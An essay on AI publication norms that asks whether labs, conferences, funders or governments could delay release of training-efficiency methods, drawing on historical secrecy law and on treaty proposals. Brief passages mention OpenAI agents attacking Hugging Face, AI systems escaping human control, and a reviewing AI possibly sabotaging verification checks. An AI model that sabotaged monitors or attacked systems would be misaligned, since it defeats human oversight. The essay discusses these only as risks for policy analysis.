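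Universities and poorer countries lose most from secrecy because they have the least money for compute. Releasing weights only partly makes up for this. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, according to Commey. A delay does less harm than permanent secrecy if it really ends, because these groups would still get the method, some months late. Poorer countries might also retaliate, as Indonesia did when it stopped sharing flu samples. Countries shut out of AI research would have less reason to cooperate on AI safety.

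Critics also suspect that companies withhold things to make money or attract attention. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that Anthropic called for a possible pause in AI development days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and two months after declining to release its Mythos model. The timing justifies some suspicion, but the unpatched flaws that Mythos had found were a good reason not to release it.

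Openness can be just as self-interested. Commey notes that a company may release a model to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by its misuse. In an early OpenAI email reproduced by Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as powerful AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. A company's motives are a good reason to demand evidence from it, but we can't tell from them whether a particular delay does any good.

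### Would secrecy weaken the country that practises it?

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a National Academies panel, considered whether the United States should restrict research to keep it from the Soviet Union. The panel included scientists, executives and former officials, among them a former director of the NSA, and American intelligence agencies gave it secret briefings. The report acknowledged that controls could slow Soviet military progress, but warned that they could also "weaken both military and economic capacities" at home. Researchers would learn less from one another, mistakes would go uncorrected for longer, and good students might avoid restricted subjects. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by inventing faster.

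The National Academies panel found that a serious amount of technology was leaking to the Soviet Union, but it found no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a critical loss. It also doubted that secrecy could last, since it thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed. It considered the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers unlikely to suit other fields.

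The panel would have allowed limits on university research that met four conditions. The first is that the field moves fast and applications follow quickly, which is clearly true of AI efficiency gains. The second is that the research covers production techniques with both civilian and military uses, which is probably true of them too. The third is that an adversary would gain a significant military benefit soon, which is possible but hard to show for a general training method. The fourth is that the United States is the only source, or that any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls. AI efficiency gains usually fail this condition because Chinese companies publish such methods themselves. Even when research met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel would have given the government only 60 days to request changes to a paper, and the university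 could still have published it.

This is good evidence against broad controls, but it depends on the rival being the Soviet Union. The panel accepted some leakage because it thought American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, so American AI companies can't count on the same advantage. Staying ahead of a rival country also doesn't help much if the danger comes from a careless developer at home.

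### What a few months are good for

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it takes away a leader's chance to slow down. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls after its system works. With a year's lead, it can do this and still be ahead, but with only four months it has to skip some of the work or let a possibly less careful rival overtake it. Publishing methods shortens leads, and the more developers are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without controls.

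Bostrom thought openness did less harm while advanced AI was still far off, because whatever developers published would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. That argument has weakened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers should slow down and use the time wisely. But a company that withholds a method doesn't have to slow down, and can use the whole lead it gains to make its next model more capable.

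Time can also help people outside the laboratories. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. She thinks that trying to keep such a capability scarce forever would fail and require ever more intrusive surveillance, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. A limited delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer without secrecy.

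In Toner's examples, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and software makers could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have anything similar. Against biological attacks, officials could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for this kind of resilience over restricting access, because restrictions rely on a single chokepoint while resilience spreads defences across society. That is a good reason to build resilience whether or not anyone delays publication.

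Commey's equations suggest that how fast defenders prepare matters more than how long the delay lasts. Suppose chosen defenders have a head start of τ years before public release and put protection in place at rate μ, while adversaries develop a substitute at rate λS. The chance that the defenders finish before both the substitute and the release is μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)). If adversaries need 1.05 years on average and defenders need two, a six-month head start gives the defenders an 18 per cent chance of finishing in time, and doubling the head start raises it only to 26 per cent. If the defenders need about five months instead, six months gives them a 60 per cent chance.

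Some problems need far more time than withholding papers can provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would require many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, whose developers are behind by much less than that. Toner makes the case for adaptation only for misuse, and is less hopeful that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. If Lifland is right, withholding papers could help people prepare for cheaper hacking tools, but would leave most of the work on controlling superintelligent AI undone.

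## What could make a publication norm for AI efficiency gains hold?

Only employers can now reliably keep AI efficiency gains unpublished, and they do it when secrecy suits the business. Colleagues, conferences and funders can put some pressure on university researchers but very little on firms. American secrecy law is stronger, but Congress wrote it for nuclear weapons and patent applications, and courts might not let the government apply it to papers on training methods. A well-designed norm could probably delay publication of a few expensive discoveries by some months. It would do much less to hold back methods that people can find with a handful of chips. It would also need the agreement of Chinese developers who gain from publishing.

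### Reputation, conferences and preprint servers

Disapproval from colleagues is the weakest penalty, and it works best when a field already agrees on what is shameful. In 1974, biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments that already worried many of them. But AI researchers admire people who make training cheaper, and DeepSeek became famous largely for doing so and explaining how. A norm against publishing such methods would have to make researchers ashamed of what they now consider one of the field's main achievements.

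Competition for staff can make a company care more about its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He may overrate his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because frontier labs compete for the same few thousand people. It would work badly for secrecy, though, because candidates can see whether a company publishes its safety tests but can't see a training method it has withheld, and many of them want to publish.

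Conferences can reject papers and penalise authors for what they post elsewhere. From 2018 until early 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, restricted preprints to keep its reviewing anonymous. Authors could not post a paper under their own names in the month before the submission deadline or while it was under review. A similar rule could require proof that someone had reviewed a training method for risk before it went online. Checking would be easy, because preprint servers date everything they post. But the association dropped its rule after years of complaints that it held authors back in a fast-moving field, even though it delayed preprints by only a few months. Conferences also have no power over a company that publishes a technical report on its own website, as DeepSeek did with V3.

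Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators check whether a submission is scholarly and on topic, but not whether it is correct. In October 2025 the computer science section tightened its rules and stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because language models had made them easy to produce. The moderators of bioRxiv, the equivalent server for biology, already screen for papers that might endanger public health. arXiv could likewise hold papers on efficient training for an outside reviewer.

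If arXiv rejected a paper, its author could post it on GitHub or a personal page within minutes. Unlike the journals of 1940, a preprint server controls only the most convenient way to reach other researchers, so a rejection would lose the author some readers but cause very little delay. arXiv would also have to reject the paper before it appeared, because the server keeps earlier versions public even when an author withdraws the work.

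### Funders and employers

The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines because it paid for most of the research. No public funder has that position in AI, where companies pay for nearly all the large experiments. But universities depend on outsiders for computing power. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives American researchers access to chips they could not afford. Its managers could require grantees to send in any efficient training method they found with those chips before publishing it.

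A government grant condition that restricts publication might not survive in court. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that would have made Stanford researchers get the NIH's permission before discussing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. It would also go against a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, which says that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials who need to control them should classify them. Private foundations and cloud companies have more freedom to set such conditions, because the First Amendment limits only the government. But a rule enforced through grants would still bind the groups with the least compute and would not affect the leading firms.

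Employment contracts can enforce a publication norm inside firms. Staff at a frontier lab agree to keep its methods confidential, and the company can fire anyone who breaks that agreement without first having to convince a court that a paper is dangerous.

A dispute at OpenAI shows both the power and the drawbacks of this. On 9 October 2026, the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he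 had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three said they feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That would be harmful even if they did break the rules. A norm of restraint depends on employees who exchange information with other laboratories and outside evaluators, because nobody else can tell whether a company is keeping its commitments. Those employees are also the most likely to be accused of saying too much. A company that wanted to join such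 a norm would need to write down in advance which outsiders its staff may talk to, and about what.

Employment contracts also restrict the employee, not the company. DeepMind can delay a paper for six months, or publish it tomorrow if that would help sell Gemini. To bind themselves, the labs would have to make promises to one another, which American competition law might not allow. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding among its members, although the society argued that competing on price endangered the public. An agreement among frontier labs to withhold cheaper methods could face the same objection, especially if it kept their prices up. Congress could exempt the labs, but the government would then have a large say in what they withheld.

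### Could the government simply make a method secret?

The strongest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons and their fuel as "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it is created until officials release it. The rule applies even to someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the act as a model for controlling dangerous AI research.

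The government tested the rule against *The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates from published sources and interviews. When the magazine prepared to print his article, the government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would keep some information from the public for a while, but that mistakenly allowing the article might help bring about a nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur, that contained much the same material. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

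The strongest secrecy law in the country therefore delayed one magazine article by about half a year. It failed because someone outside the case had the same information, and many voluntary agreements fail the same way. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still open.

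It would be harder to defend a similar rule for AI. American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to go on printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not overcome a heavy presumption against such orders. Justice Potter Stewart would have accepted one only if disclosure would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. A paper on efficient training can hardly meet that test, because somebody would first have to read it, train a model with it and then misuse the model or lose control of it. The government could not easily avoid the problem by restricting only the code, either. In 1996 a federal court ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, holding that source code is speech, and in 2000 an appeals court in another case agreed that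 the First Amendment protects it.

People can sign away some of their right to publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the CIA's agreement with Frank Snepp, a former officer who had promised to submit his writing for review and then published a book without doing so. The government took his profits. If the NSA requires security clearances for AI work on cryptography, as it was considering in December 2026, researchers who accept them will probably have to sign similar agreements. The government could then enforce those agreements without a new secrecy law.

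The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the Patent Office used against George Davida, lets an inventor under a secrecy order claim compensation. But the law has a large gap, because in practice it reaches only people who apply for a patent. It doesn't cover a company that keeps its training method as a trade secret or a student who posts one online.

Export controls reach further because they can require a licence for sending technical information abroad, or even for sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same building, which counts as a "deemed export". Scher and colleagues suggest using this rule for restricted AI research. But the main American export rules generally exempt information that is already public and basic research that researchers are free to publish. A researcher might therefore need a licence to email a method privately to someone in Beijing, but not to post it on the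 internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule to control the weights of the largest closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

The exemption could work against a voluntary norm, because it covers basic research only while the researchers have accepted no restrictions on publishing it. If a university group agreed to hold back a method, and that kind of technology was on the government's control list, the group might need a licence to discuss its own work with a foreign student until the hold ended. Anyone setting up a norm would need to get this clarified first.

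### A norm in detail

A group of conferences, funders and laboratories that wanted to adopt such a norm without a new law would first have to define which results it covered. It might cover any method for training general-purpose models that cuts the compute needed for a given score by at least 20 per cent in the paper's largest experiment, or whose savings grow as the experiments get bigger. It would exempt safety techniques and methods for a single application, such as reading X-rays. Reviewers would need the power to count the savings from related papers together, since small savings compound. The norm would also have to cover reports that reveal which published ideas worked in a very large training run.

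Three members of a standing panel could read each paper and decide within two weeks. But most of the people best able to judge a training method work for companies that would want to use it. Breit's reviewers in 1940 were all joining the same war effort, and the NSA had no commercial interest. An AI panel could rely on academics and retired engineers and bar them from joining a frontier lab for a year afterwards, but somebody would have to pay them enough to accept that restriction.

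If the panel decided to hold a paper, six months would be a reasonable limit. The hold would expire automatically, or end early if another group published the method. A longer hold gains little when many groups are working on the same idea. If others publish a withheld method at a constant rate, after M months on average, a hold of T months delays publication by an average of M × (1 − e^(−T/M)) months. When M is 4, a six-month hold delays publication by 3.1 months and a twelve-month hold by only 3.8. When M is 24, the delays are 5.3 and 9.4 months. The panel could therefore justify a longer hold only for an idea that few others were likely to find.

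Authors could prove when they made a discovery by using a sealed deposit or a hash like the one Google's quantum researchers published. The French Academy of Sciences has kept sealed letters for this purpose for centuries. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski deposited one about chain reactions in uranium in October 1939, and it stayed sealed until after the war. Conferences would then have to accept the paper even if a rival had published first. Since 2018, the journal *PLOS Biology* has similarly considered papers from authors whose rivals published first, as long as they submit within six months of the first paper.

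During the hold, the panel could give the full paper to a government testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and tell regulators and selected defenders only how much compute the method saved. Whether the authors' employer may use the method during the hold is a harder question. If it can, the norm gives the company a six-month lead with the field's approval. A ban would remove the suspicion that the norm serves the company, but no company would accept a ban unless its competitors did too, and none could check whether the others were complying. It might be realistic to let a company use a held method if it tells the testing body how much compute it has saved.

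Finally, if a researcher refuses to comply, participating conferences could reject that person's papers for two years, and participating funders could turn down their applications. These penalties would be serious for a doctoral student, but a company that had never joined would face none.

### Two methods the norm might have met

The norm would have been very hard to apply to Muon, a way of adjusting a network's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in the autumn of 2024, partly through a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. Muon made training 1.35 times as fast. In a larger test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the level of the full GPT-2 in 10 hours with Muon, instead of 13.3. Jordan posted the code and results online and described the method in a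 blog post that December. In February 2025, Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard method in its own experiments, and it later used a version to train its Kimi K2 model.

Muon clears the 20 per cent threshold, but the panel would not have seen it in time, because there was no editor and the contest depended on people sharing their code so that others could improve on it. A ban from conferences would not have deterred Jordan, who got a job at OpenAI without publishing a conference paper on the method. The panel might also have misjudged Muon's importance, since experts were still arguing over the size of the gain almost a year after the method became public. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested Muon and similar methods against a carefully tuned version of the standard one, and found that the speed-up shrank from 1.4 times in small models to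 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

DeepMind's 2022 advice on how much data to train on is a much better candidate. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that a developer with more compute should increase model size and data in equal proportion, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. OpenAI had earlier advised putting most of the extra compute into size. Under the old rule the best size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, and under the new one to about C^0.5. If the two rules agree for some small model, a developer who follows the old rule with a thousand times as much compute will train a model 1,000^0.23, or nearly five, times too big. A university group would hardly notice the difference, but a frontier lab would waste a large part of its budget.

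Perhaps half a dozen companies could have done this study in 2022, and all of them could tell their staff not to publish. A six-month hold might well have lasted until the end of September. But the finding was still easy to leak, because an engineer could remember "use 20 tokens for each parameter" and use it at a new job without taking any documents. Anyone who released a model and stated its size and the amount of training data would also have given a strong hint.

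Delaying DeepMind's paper would have harmed other groups, because more public projects would have trained models too large for their compute. BigScience, an international group of researchers, made this mistake with BLOOM, an open model it began training on a French public supercomputer in March 2022, less than three weeks before the paper came out. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and about 2 training tokens for each. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so by DeepMind's rule the best use of the same compute would have been a model of about 57 billion parameters with about 20 tokens for each. That model would also have cost much less to run.

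So the norm is easiest to enforce at the firms that need it least. DeepMind's managers could enforce a hold on a discovery like this, but by 2025 they were delaying such papers anyway. For firms like that, the useful part of the norm might be the expiry date, which would oblige them to publish eventually.

### A treaty to stop the research itself

An American publication norm could not bind Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a treaty, led by the two countries and open to all others, that would last until people knew how to build superintelligent AI safely, possibly for decades.

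The draft treaty limits both compute and research. It forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

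Better methods would soon undo that arrangement. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the small cluster could train it in a week. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. Barnett likewise concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people would still know the methods.

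The treaty would restrict four kinds of work: training methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper, ways of training across scattered computers, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. A new international body would sort this work into controlled research, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

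This compulsory moratorium goes far beyond a norm about papers, but parts of it would suit a milder scheme. Each country would set up a secure channel for people who discover a forbidden result by accident, and a voluntary panel would need one too. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. They think governments could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

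The draft's definitions are a weak point. It covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, and leaves the new body to decide what those words mean and to change the categories later. The possibility of prison for a researcher who guesses wrong makes this vagueness much more troubling, though some vagueness is sensible in a field that changes so fast.

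### How would anyone check?

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. He sorts them into four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, checking how known chips are used, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to do the most to expose covert projects. Governments could reward informants, as the American financial regulator does by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's whole family. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only that it had found a new training method. Another could check people's requests to AI models for forbidden research.

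Scher also singles out the review of training runs on monitored chips. A secret group that finds a better method on a small hidden cluster would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would be watching all the large ones. They would compare the code with known methods and stop the run if it contained something new. This would work well for a discovery like DeepMind's, which helps mainly at large scale, but it would not stop anyone from using a method that makes a small hidden cluster dangerous by itself.

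Scher lists twelve measures for declared organisations in order of priority. Prepublication review, the measure in the catalogue closest to a publication norm, is eighth. That ranking seems right for a ban on research, since a company secretly breaking the ban won't send its results to a reviewer. The review mostly catches honest researchers who don't realise their work is restricted, like McMillan and Abelson in 1940.

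Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe they would be caught. If he is right, and progress is proportional to effort, a hundredfold fall in compute would take at least 26 years, instead of two and a half at the sixfold rate. So a ban could slow progress a great deal even if some people broke it.

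He regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem, because small clusters are hard to detect. The problem gets much worse if AI systems can do the research themselves. A covert project would then need only chips, with no staff to recruit, interview or turn into informants. People can copy an AI system in moments, and may be able to run smaller ones on home computers. Monitoring AI systems does at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Barnett adds that researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that governments might keep inspectors out of classified programmes, so that even an honest government could not prove it had nothing to hide.

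Some of the tools that could help a norm hold don't exist yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of each kind of measure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers or protecting whistleblowers. They judged that defining and banning research on algorithms, and monitoring researchers' computers, would take significant effort. They put automated auditors, which had no working prototypes, in the lowest category. AI tools for reviewing code have spread since then, but Scher still worries that a clever developer could fool them, or that the reviewing AI might itself try to sabotage the check.

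### Surveillance and its abuses

Scher's catalogue of measures for catching secret AI research includes searches, polygraph tests, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' devices. Scher concedes that governments could also use these measures for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to steal secrets. Barnett and colleagues accept that their own proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development.

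Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom. If a company builds a superintelligent system that obeys its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose keeping the restrictions narrow and having several countries oversee them. People who expect superintelligence soon may find this persuasive, but others would have to accept definite surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arise. The safeguards would also be weakest in authoritarian countries, where people need them most. The draft would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but a potential informant in such a country may fear the home state itself.

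The number of people such monitoring would have to cover depends on who can advance the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring a few hundred highly paid volunteers is very different from monitoring everyone who might discover an efficiency gain like Muon.

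Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The treaty is meant to meet that objection by including China, but it depends on each side believing it could catch the other cheating.

### The proposals of 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 focus on how companies build and test models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request doesn't mention publication, but the tools could still help a future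 norm, because anyone who can verify how fast a company is advancing will also learn something about its unpublished methods.

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of them governs the publication of papers, but the evaluators could still help support a norm. Anthropic has started working with outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, and such people could confirm that a company was complying with a hold on publication without revealing the method. They would need clear rules about whom they could tell, or they might end up in the same kind of dispute as the three researchers at OpenAI.

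Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 14 days of progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by about 7 per cent. The promise would delay less than that, because progress won't stop completely during the wait. Over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumes, the waits would total 12 weeks. But the promise does restrict the company's own use of a powerful research tool, which a publication norm would not do.

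*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none of the described provisions concerns publishing research. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering efficiency gains. It would let a federal AI centre require companies to accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them. Officials might read "inputs" to include training methods, but the limit would apply to what a company does in its own data centres, so a university group could still publish a method that made the limit easier to evade. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability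 would fall almost fifteenfold in that time.
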